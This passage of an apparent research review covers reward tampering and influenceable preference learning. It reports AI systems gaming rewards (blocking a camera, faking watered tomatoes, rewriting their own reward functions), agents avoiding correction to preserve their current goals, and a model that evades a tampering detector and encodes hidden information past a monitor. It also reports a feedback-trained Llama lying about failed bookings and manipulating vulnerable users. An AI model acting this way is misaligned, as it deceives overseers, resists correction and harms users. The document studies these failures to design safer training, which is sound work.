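When these reasons lead an assistant to stop asking questions, it is serving the payoff function correctly. But Garber and colleagues point out that this function may leave out some things the human cares about, such as being consulted. They also assume a single round and do not establish how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

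### Feedback from people who saw only the log

The assistants in these games aim for what the human really wants. RLHF instead learns from people's comparisons, and the usual method assumes that those people saw everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out the consequences when they saw only part of it.

In their model, a person sees an observation $o$ of a complete course of events $s$ and has a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what really happened. If $G(s)$ is the true value of $s$, the person judges the observation by

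$$\bar G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

and compares two observations in the Boltzmann-rational way. The standard method attributes these judgements to the events themselves. When each course of events produces a fixed observation, it learns how good the events look, and the system it trains maximises that.

Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, and a failure with the error message hidden −5. Skipping the installation is worth 0. An honest attempt is worth $(6-4)/2 = 1$ on average, and an attempt with errors hidden is worth $(6-5)/2 = 0.5$. But a failure with errors hidden leaves the log empty, as skipping does. If the person thinks an empty log means a hidden failure with probability $p$, she values an empty log at $-5p$, so hiding errors looks worth $(6-5p)/2$ to her. This is more than the honest attempt's 1 whenever $p$ is below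 0.8. At $p = 0.5$ it is 1.75, and the system learns to hide its errors.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Compared with a truly optimal policy, the system looks better and makes people overestimate it more. The opposite fault, overjustification, arises when people are too sceptical. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the person suspects that the system skipped the installation, the system may produce a long log that she would rather not read. It gives up real value to stop her underestimating its work. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but isn't shows at least one of these faults relative to any truly optimal policy that doesn't also look best.

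The natural remedy is to model what people believe when they give feedback. The standard method learned the wrong behaviour in four small simulated tests. A method with the correct model of the person's beliefs learned the right behaviour in three of them, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the learned behaviour still hid errors because the feedback didn't contain enough information to identify the right values.

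For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system suppressed errors. If the person thinks the two cases are equally likely, her feedback reveals only their average value. If that average is 6, both cases could be worth 6, or a success could be worth 0 without suppression and 12 with it. A system that settles on the second pair of values will suppress errors, even though it models her beliefs correctly, and more feedback of the same kind cannot correct it. When the feedback does determine the values, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the model of her beliefs cause only small errors in what the system learns.

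No one can realistically write down a person's probabilities for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe beliefs in terms of a smaller number of features that people care about. In their example, an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it was holding the ball. A system with an accurate model of their beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping, and so learn the intended task from mistaken feedback.

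This works if people's beliefs vary enough across what they see. If the evaluators always believed that the hand was near the ball exactly as strongly as they believed it was holding the ball, their feedback could not separate the value of the two. A clip that clearly showed the hand near the ball but not holding it would make it possible to separate them. Lang and Forré also show that the model of people's beliefs needn't be exact, as long as it can represent every set of values and judgements the true model allows and the feedback still determines the values. They suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models but have not tested this.

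### What uninfluenceable learning leaves open

Uninfluenceable learning would remove one motive for misleading people, which is to get a convenient answer. Suppose the assistant could book graphics processors much more easily than ordinary machines. A riggable learner could show the human a good graphics machine next to a broken ordinary one, and count her choice as a preference for graphics processors. An uninfluenceable learner with a correct model of how she chooses has no reason to offer her this choice, because almost anyone would pick the working machine, whichever type they prefer.

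But the assistant with the fake menu is already an uninfluenceable learner of this kind. The human's preference is fixed before the game starts, and the assistant misleads her about the computers to learn that preference accurately. Such learners also still have an incentive to filter a list, replace a manual with a summary, or act without permission, because none of these requires changing the reward function. In the off-switch examples, the assistant may have nothing left to learn about the human's values.

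The condition also does not rule out deceptive inflation. With unlimited comparisons covering every possible course of events, the standard method in Lang and colleagues' model learns the same reward function whatever the agent does. The agent can't influence that function, but the function rewards it for appearing to do well. Counterfactual learning can have the same fault. If people would have judged the default policy by an incomplete log, the agent adopts the values they would have expressed after reading that log.

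A direct learner with an accurate model of people's beliefs does better, although it has to rely on its prior for whatever the feedback leaves undetermined. If designers also want people to see the full list and make the final decision, they have to include this in the reward or restrict what the assistant can do. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could disclose when they are hiding something and let the user override it.

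## Removing the motive to influence the answers

A direct or counterfactual learner cannot change the reward function that scores it. But a direct learner needs a model of how people answer, and a counterfactual learner needs a default policy. Other designs let the agent change the reward function during the run, but score the agent so that it gains nothing by doing so.

### Scoring plans by the present reward function

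An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up its future rewards, and whichever reward function is installed at each moment calculates that moment's reward. If the agent can install a more generous function, its total goes up. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem, in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution, current-reward optimisation, has the agent predict where each plan would lead and score the whole plan by the function it holds now. If $\Theta_t$ is the function installed at time $t$ and $S_t$ is the state of the world, an agent planning at time $k$ maximises

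$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

If an agent scores future outcomes with today's reward function, the higher rewards from a more generous function installed tomorrow don't count toward the total. But the new function will still determine what the agent does tomorrow. For example, if a user corrects its reward at noon, the agent might spend the morning pushing rocks into a goal area and the afternoon pushing them out again. An agent can deal with this inconsistency in two ways when it plans.

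An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function predicts that its later actions will serve the new function. Those actions would usually score badly under its current function, so it has a reason to prevent the change. An agent that ignores such changes plans as if it would pursue its current function until the end of the run. If the function does change, the agent starts planning with the new one.

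The naïve "Cake or Death" agent avoids the question because it anticipates changes to its values. An agent that ignored those changes would expect to cause three deaths whether or not it asked. It would value asking and not asking equally, at 1.5, so it would have no reason to do either one over the other.

Everitt and colleagues show that if an agent anticipates changes to its reward function, the only motive it can have regarding the function is to preserve it. This result needs the same three assumptions as counterfactual learning. An agent that ignores changes has no motive to influence the function, even without the assumption that the function gives no information about how the world works. It plans as if it will never look at later versions of the function, so it has no reason to change them for the information they would give it.

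A designer may get either kind of agent without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to ignore changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions it actually takes next, tend to anticipate them.

### Five agents in one gridworld

The grid of rocks and diamonds shows how much this choice matters. One setting determines the reward for each rock in the goal area, and another does the same for diamonds. Each can be +1 or −1, and initially rocks are worth +1 and diamonds −1. Both settings are corrected when the agent steps on the user's square, and two other squares each flip one setting. The agent starts directly above the user with a wall to its right, so its shortest route to the rocks crosses the user's square.

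| Agent | What it does about the settings | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Sets both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward agent that anticipates changes | Walks around the user and avoids the other two squares | Rocks |
| Current-reward agent that ignores changes | Crosses the user's square on its way | Diamonds |
| Direct learner | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |
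| Counterfactual learner | Predicts how the user would have set them | Diamonds |

The standard learner tampers with the settings because every object then adds to its reward. The second agent leaves the settings alone but takes a detour to avoid a correction, because the correction would lead it to collect diamonds, which is harmful under its present reward function. This detour is also tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the user expected the agent not to walk around them.

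The third agent collects diamonds partly by luck. It sets out to collect rocks, happens to cross the user's square, and then plans with a new function. If the user stood in a far corner, it would go straight to the rocks and never receive the correction. The direct learner would walk to the corner, and the counterfactual learner could predict the correction without going there.

Protecting the present reward function is sometimes useful. Everitt and colleagues say the choice of agent depends on whether it matters more to guard the function against accidents or to let the user change it. If a software bug were about to undo the user's corrections to the settings, the second agent would be better.

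### Compensating the agent for a change

A designer can also cancel whatever the agent would gain from a change, while leaving it free to foresee the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, illustrate this with a robot at a concert venue. Half the people are old enough to drink, and a person's appearance matches their side of the age limit two thirds of the time. The robot can give someone a wristband, refuse one, or check their ID. Checking subtracts 1 from its reward. If it doesn't check, there is a 1% chance that a human will, and if the robot was wrong, the human corrects the wristband and the robot loses 1.

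Later the same robot works at the bar. It gets 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without. Suppose it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. It is wrong a third of the time, so its expected penalty is 1/300, and half the people end up with wristbands, for a total of

$$\tfrac12 - \tfrac1{300} \approx 0.497.$$

The agent gives everyone a wristband because this raises the penalty only to 1/200 and lets it serve almost everybody, for a total of 0.99.

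The remedy is a single corrective payment when the robot moves from the door to the bar. If $R$ is the reward for the door, $R'$ the reward for the bar, and $h$ the history so far, the payment is

$$C = V^*(R,h) - V(R',\pi,h).$$

The first term is the most the robot could have expected under the old function, and the second is what it does expect under the new one. The compensation therefore subtracts what each person is worth at the bar, which is 1 with a wristband and 0 without, and leaves only the penalties at the door. The robot now compares −1/300 for judging by looks with −1/200 for giving everyone a wristband, so it judges by looks. The compensation is already fixed when the robot is at the bar, so the robot still serves only people with wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove in general that such an agent acts optimally for the old function before the change and for the new one after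 it.

The payment has to use the agent's own estimates, even where they are wrong. Suppose the designers value a wristband at 0.99 and the robot values it at 1. The robot then keeps a gain of 0.01 on each wristband, while giving one to someone who looks too young raises its expected penalty by only 1/300, so it again gives everyone a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that the arrangement isn't stable, since the agent would lose nothing by deleting the payment.

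Another method counts the reward for serving drinks only when a human has checked the person's ID. In those cases the wristband always matches the person's age, so the robot can't gain by handing out extra wristbands. The robot can never rule out a human check, so it has to act sensibly with everyone. Unlike a default policy, this method takes into account what humans actually decide during the run.

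An indifferent agent has no reason to help people correct it. Armstrong and O'Rourke hoped that later research would produce agents that actively assist the people guiding them.

### Judging an action the agent did not take

Suppose a personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns from the ratings. It may learn to put the user in a generous mood, because that raises the ratings. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) remove this incentive in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* by separating the action that affects the user from the action the user rates.

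The user rates how desirable an action is overall, including its later consequences. The agent therefore only needs to choose the action with the highest expected rating at each step. On every step, the algorithm:

1. draws an action $a$ from the agent's current policy, and separately draws a query $k$, another possible action, from the same policy;
2. carries out $a$, which may affect the user or the rating equipment;
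3. asks the user to rate $k$;
4. makes $k$ more or less likely in future according to the rating.

Suppose the assistant is equally likely to work or to flatter. The user would honestly rate work at 1 and flattery at 0, but flattery makes the user add 10 to the next rating.

| Action rated | Average rating if it is the action taken | Average rating if drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
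| Flatter | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With separate draws, flattery happens half the time whichever action the user is rating, so it adds 5 to both average ratings. Work still leads by 1, as it would if flattery didn't affect the ratings.

The general proof has the same structure. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest rating of $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. The algorithm moves the policy's parameters in the direction $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$, which makes $k$ more likely, in proportion to the rating. On average the change is

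$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last term splits into a product because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. Tampering therefore has no effect on the average change.

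This depends on tampering adding the same amount to every rating, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. Some actions raise their own ratings in particular. If flattery added 10 only to the ratings of flattery, the separate draws would give it an average of 5, against 1 for work. Some protection remains if the assistant rarely flatters to begin with. At a 5% chance of flattery, the bonus averages 0.5, so work still has the higher average.

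### Feedback made of movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Its task is to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

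| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner, penalised for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from ratings of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning with decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from ratings of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient with decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
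| Learner whose rewards bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gains nothing from the blocks but still disturbs them in 6% of episodes, so the best decoupled agent tampers no more often than an agent with no motive. Most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with step-by-step approval, before any decoupling. Agents trained this way didn't seek out the blocks, but they tampered with them when the blocks lay on their route to the apples. Decoupling reduced this tampering.

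The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector caught every tampering episode by a standard agent that it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are from 2020, after roughly 100 million training steps. The approval was unrealistically good because it came from a neural network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never carried out, without seeing what they would lead to.

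### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Later work developed the part of the method that had helped most. In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise only the reward for its present step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. In a causal influence diagram of this design, no path runs from an action to the rewards of later steps, so the agent has no incentive to use one step to inflate the reward for a later one. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

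They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same step-by-step rewards.

- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model wrote test cases and then a program, which it had to get past its own tests. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and bad programs. The short-sighted version got less measured reward, but its programs did better on independent tests.
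- **Loan applications.** A language model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from its summary. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right decision. Ordinary training led the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, and a monitor didn't catch this. The short-sighted version decided about as well as is possible without that information.
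- **Boxes and a camera.** An agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it saw the box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in both boxes, but the short-sighted version pushed in one.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. In the loan task, the researchers also had a frozen copy of a model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The summariser began to hide nationality in the summaries again, because it could gain by signalling to the frozen model.

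In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested learned approval on the camera grid. In the original researchers' released data, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with exact approval. Heath replaced the exact approval with classifiers that estimated whether a step belonged to intended or cheating behaviour. The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. It trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, as Heath acknowledges, so the result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

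### Corrupting what the reward function observes

An agent that blocks its camera leaves its reward function unchanged but gives it false information. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because an agent with no motive to change its reward function may still have a motive to give it false information. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. In another version of the rocks and diamonds example, the agent can in effect tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its view with them and going to the goal area.

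If the agent navigates with the same camera that its reward function uses, covering the lens also blocks the agent's own view. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes this deterrent and so can make tampering more attractive.

One remedy is to calculate the reward from the complete history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward function can reward the agent only as long as it follows that policy. This proves that a suitable function exists, but a designer who already knew the policy could program the agent to follow it directly. A useful function would have to recognise success achieved in many ways.

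In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed another remedy, which is to calculate the reward from the agent's belief state. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can still represent the real diamond's position, because it needs this to predict what it will see when the picture comes off. But the reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly. Suppose one version of the agent's predictive model writes 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version writes it as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates such changes may protect its old predictive model from improvement, whereas an agent that ignores them has no motive to influence the model.

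Language models also score well on rewards that depend on corrupted observations, though it is less clear why. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four models on text versions of older gridworlds. One is a tomato-watering task in which the agent can make tomatoes look watered without watering them. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the reward it could observe and 3.41 on the hidden measure of real performance, while another model scored 5.01 on both. The prompts didn't explain the task or its rewards, so a model may have found the false observations by chance, without intending to deceive.

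### What the agent no longer plans for

These designs have a drawback. Suppose a robot has to start making a pie before Alice can tell it which filling she wants. Its current reward function rewards apple, although she is just as likely to want blueberry or cherry.

A current-reward robot that ignores changes has no preference between starting with the crust and starting with the apple filling, since both lead to an apple pie. But starting with the crust lets it make whatever Alice asks for, while starting with the filling succeeds only one time in three. A robot that anticipates changes has a reason to keep Alice from mentioning cherries. A robot trained on approval starts with the crust if its overseer sees why that is wise, which is easy for a pie but not for a strategy that no human understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled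 top players but proved brilliant. Their method would probably not find such a move. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think the risks are still too limited to justify the loss.

A direct learner works out for itself that it should start with the crust, though planning for several possible reward functions can take much more computation.

### Tampering without a motive

All these designs remove a reward-based motive for tampering, but a system might still tamper out of a habit it learned elsewhere. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions in a later task, though they hadn't been trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1%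 of cases, and the training sequence may never arise naturally. However, retraining the models not to game the earlier tasks didn't eliminate the behavior.

A system can also shift the reward function it is learning without gaining reward from the shift. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes language models that exploit learning from human feedback in a way that reinforces unwanted behaviour, such as promoting a brand. The models can do this without being aware that they are in training. For instance, if a model's best-written answers happened to praise one brand, people who chose those answers for the writing could teach the reward function to favour the brand. Scoring the model's plans by its present reward function would not prevent this, because the shift is not part of those plans.

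## People whose answers and values can be changed

A direct learner has no motive to steer its goal, because it treats what people want as a fact that its actions can't change. But someone who uses the same assistant for ten years will change their mind about many things, sometimes because of the assistant. "What this person wants" could then mean any of several reward functions, and the agent's actions help determine which one the person comes to hold.

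### A reward function inside the state

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe such cases with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It consists of:

- a set of states of the world, $s$;
- a set of cognitive states, $\theta$, which cover anything in the person that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods;
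- a set of actions, $a$;
- a rule $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ for how the world and the person change;
- a reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state.

The agent's action can therefore change the person as well as the world. We can use each $R_\theta$ to evaluate every step of a run, including steps at which the person was in a different cognitive state. The model does not specify which of these evaluations should count.

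In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob and the believer Bob score the system's actions as follows.

| | Do nothing | Show theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | 100 |

Before Bob believes the theories, he doesn't want to see them even if he would come to believe them, but once he does believe them, he wants to see them even if he later stops. No policy is best under both reward functions, so Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

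### Eight ways to score the same run

To get a best policy, the designer has to choose an objective, a rule that turns all these judgements into one number for each run. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to a three-step run, where $\theta_0$ is Bob's state at the start and $\theta_3$ is his state at the end.

| Objective | Whose judgement scores step $t$ | Bob starts as himself | Bob starts as a believer |
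|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is then, $\theta_t$ | Shows theories every time | Shows theories every time |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up, $\theta_3$ | Shows theories every time | Shows theories every time |
| Initial reward | Bob as he began, $\theta_0$ | Does nothing | Shows theories every time |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would be then without the system | Does nothing | Shows them once, then stops |
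| Constrained real-time | Bob as he is then, but the system may not alter how he develops | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Myopic | Bob as he is now, with no later steps counted | Does nothing | Shows theories every time |
| Privileged | One version of Bob that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must do at least as well as under inaction | Does nothing | Does nothing |

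Under real-time reward, the first showing loses 100 and the next two gain 100 each. The total of 100 is more than the 30 from doing nothing, so the system converts Bob. The incentive to convert him is even stronger under final reward. Even a single showing counts as 100 instead of 10, because Bob judges it after it has converted him.

Under real-time reward, a two-step run would be too short for conversion to increase the total, which would be 0 with conversion and 20 without it. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the average reward per step after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system with a long enough horizon will make the change.

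Real-time reward also adds up scores from different versions of Bob as if they shared a scale. Suppose believing Bob gave scores of 10 and −10 instead of 100 and −100. His preferences would be the same, but the reward from showing theories for $H$ steps would total $-100 + 10(H-1)$, which is always less than the $10H$ from doing nothing. The system would leave him alone however long the run lasted. The same problem arose with the relative size of the banker and doctor rewards in the example of the child with two parents.

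Shortening the horizon prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others. A myopic recommender serves clickbait because its objective counts immediate clicks but not the later loss of trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Under the initial-reward objective, the system gets no credit for what Bob comes to think. But if he is already a believer when the system starts, it keeps him one, and would convert him again if he recovered by chance. This objective can also move people away from the preferences they started with. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Left alone, he never tries. A system that maximises his initial reward function makes him a poet and keeps him at it, although he then rates every step −10. The natural-shifts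 objective gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the system.

The two objectives that never convert Bob are cautious to the point of uselessness in many cases. In most of the paper's examples, the constrained system can do nothing at all. ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", first requires

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

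where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ by the function $R_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some version of the person without making it worse for another. Original Bob loses from any showing, so inaction is the only policy that passes.

These objectives are idealised, but Carroll and colleagues find rough counterparts in current practice. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery in it has already influenced them.

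### What an uninfluenceable learner does to Bob

Uninfluenceability doesn't rule out any of the eight objectives. A designer can fix the reward as how pleased Bob is at each step, provided the history records his reactions. The agent then can't influence which reward function it is scored on, but it still turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective defined over complete runs can be written as a single fixed reward in an ordinary decision problem.

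The process becomes riggable if the designer describes it as learning. Suppose the rule is to learn what Bob wants by asking him at the end. The agent is then certain to learn the believer's reward function if it shows him theories, and his original one if it leaves him alone, so its choice changes the expected reward function.

A direct learner avoids this only after its designer has decided whose preferences the hidden parameter represents. If the parameter represents Bob's preferences when the agent started, the agent follows the initial-reward objective. It leaves original Bob alone, but keeps showing theories to a Bob who was already a believer. A counterfactual learner whose default policy is inaction comes close to the natural-shifts objective. If Bob starts as a believer, it shows him theories once and scores 100, then does nothing and scores 10 on each later step, because by then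 he would have recovered if the agent had done nothing from the start.

The same counterfactual learner makes Derek a poet and, like the robot that kept clearing its owner's desk, ignores his complaints.

Bob's preferences on Monday are a fixed fact, and so are the preferences he would have had by Friday if nobody had switched the system on. An uninfluenceable learner can pursue either set. These and other fixed sets of preferences differ, so the designer has to choose among them before the learning starts.

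A designer could try to avoid this problem by finding a person's "true" reward function and treating their passing judgements as mistaken departures from it. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists. Even if it does, they see no practical way to find it, because the designer would need either an accurate model of every bias in people's answers or a way to put people into an ideal state of knowledge and calm before asking them.

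### Influence that people want

Refusing all influence would also rule out much help. People go to a tutor or a therapist partly in order to change. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and whose AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

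Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's. Tired Diana assigns 10 to doing nothing and −100 to a nudge, while energised Diana assigns −100 to doing nothing and 100 to a nudge. Many people would approve of the trainer and disapprove of the conspiracy theories, but an agent whose objective depends only on the structure of the problem must either convert both people or leave both alone.

A richer description might distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, since Bob could put a large penalty on becoming a believer while Diana might put none on becoming energetic. Carroll and colleagues suggest defining reward functions over changes from one cognitive state to another, which their model doesn't allow. They also think it would be hard in practice to get all the relevant information from people, so a system may well learn similar numbers for cases that deserve different treatment.

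ParetoUD does allow influence when every version of the person gains by their own standard, but such influence can still be harmful. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always falls one short of his target. The system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers two units to one, so ParetoUD allows the change. But he began with a score of −1, and with his new target and worry he ends at −5. ParetoUD compares outcomes by each version's standard separately, so it does not count the harm of moving him from one standard to another.

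*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in any single step. The right baseline would depend on the setting. It might be minimal intervention for a recommender and the effect of a human tutor for an educational system.

Such a budget would catch Bob's sudden conversion. But one of the suggested measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, gives the same distance in both directions, so a reader who goes from choosing long articles 80% of the time to 20% uses as much of the budget as one who goes from 20% to 80%. A patient manipulator could stay under the limit for each step, while a teacher who corrected one important false belief might exceed it. People usually object to manipulation because of its method, such as lying or playing on fear, which a distance between preferences does not measure.

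### People who are still finding out what they like

People's behaviour sometimes changes because they are discovering what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose true reward function is fixed but who doesn't know it yet. In its example, a film viewer tries several genres before finding that she likes thrillers most. An observer sees which films she picks, but not how much she enjoys them, and tries to infer her reward function while she is still learning it herself.

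What the observer can find out depends on how she learns. Suppose first that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average shortfall per film, compared with always choosing her best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find her favourite by simply assuming it is whatever she picked last. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who acts on this guess does almost as well as she does.

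But they also prove that no method can guarantee learning the values of her other options. One viewer might rate thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0.9, and another might rate thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0. After the same early experiments, both can end up watching only thrillers. An assistant choosing for them on a night with no thrillers could not tell them apart.

The observer has a better chance of learning her values if she keeps making mistakes of a known kind. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational about her current estimates, and those estimates converge on the truth. Her choices then continue to reveal how much the options differ in value. The observer can count how often she has chosen each option and find the values that would produce those frequencies. Her early confusion distorts the estimate less as she makes more choices.

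For example, suppose thrillers are better by 1 and her reliability $\beta$ is 1, so she picks thrillers 73% of the time once she knows her tastes. If she chose at random for her first 100 films, an observer would estimate from the counts a gap of about 0.89 after 1,000 films and 0.99 after 10,000. The observer has to know $\beta$ and see her choose a large number of films.

This case fits direct learning, but the designer's model of the viewer's choices must allow for inexperience, because someone who has never seen a thriller may honestly give the wrong answer when asked. The model must also account for the recommender's influence on her. The guarantees apply to an observer who only watches, but a recommender that showed her only comedies would stop her from discovering anything else.

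A viewer who moves from comedies to thrillers may have found out what she always liked, or the recommender may have changed her taste. A record of her choices may not show which explanation is right. If she found out what she always liked, the agent should discount her early choices as mistakes. If the recommender changed her taste, those choices are the only evidence of what she wanted before it influenced her.

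### Answers that depend on how someone asks

A single answer may reflect less of a fixed preference than the models assume. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 online participants in a standard RLHF task, where they read two AI responses and chose the better one. A later page showed them the chosen response and asked them to justify the choice, but on 200 trials it showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice in 91% of these trials, and often defended the rejected response. One participant had preferred an account of why the planet Venus became associated with Lucifer, but praised the accuracy of the other response when it was shown instead, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

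The result is weaker evidence against fixed values than it may appear. The texts were unfamiliar and the choice had no consequences, so people may have had weak preferences or paid little attention. Some of the justifications fitted the original choice, which suggests that the participant remembered it. But Wu also cites earlier experiments in which secretly reversing people's recorded political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote, so the effect isn't confined to trivial matters.

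Wu then swapped labels at random in a public dataset and trained reward models on the result. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers for a small model, and swapping about 33% halved it for a larger one. The usual check, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, barely changed with moderate swapping, falling by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped.

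AI judges can also be swayed, but in a different way from people. When an experimenter calmly told fifteen language models that they had chosen the option they had actually rejected, nine of them almost always corrected the error. When openly pressured to change its verdict, the typical model did so in 91% of cases.

The experimenter made the swaps by a fixed rule, so the study involved no trained agent that could have planned to influence people or been selected by training for doing so. Wu also tested none of the designs for removing a motive to tamper. But the study does identify a way to influence reward learning. If a platform recorded people's choices after they saw such a page, a system that controlled the page could change which reward function the platform learned, which would make the learning process riggable.

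### Language models trained for users' approval

An earlier experiment let training find such channels by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. There were four kinds of conversation:

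- users in a therapy-like chat described a harmful urge, and rated the model well if it supported them;
- users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it;
- users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who did so enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards;
- users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

The model had been safety-trained, and at first it behaved well almost everywhere except in some conversations about trying something harmful. Within a few rounds it encouraged violence and drug use, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views.

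Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, giving them background details that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else sound advice. This targeting made the behaviour harder to find, and the manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

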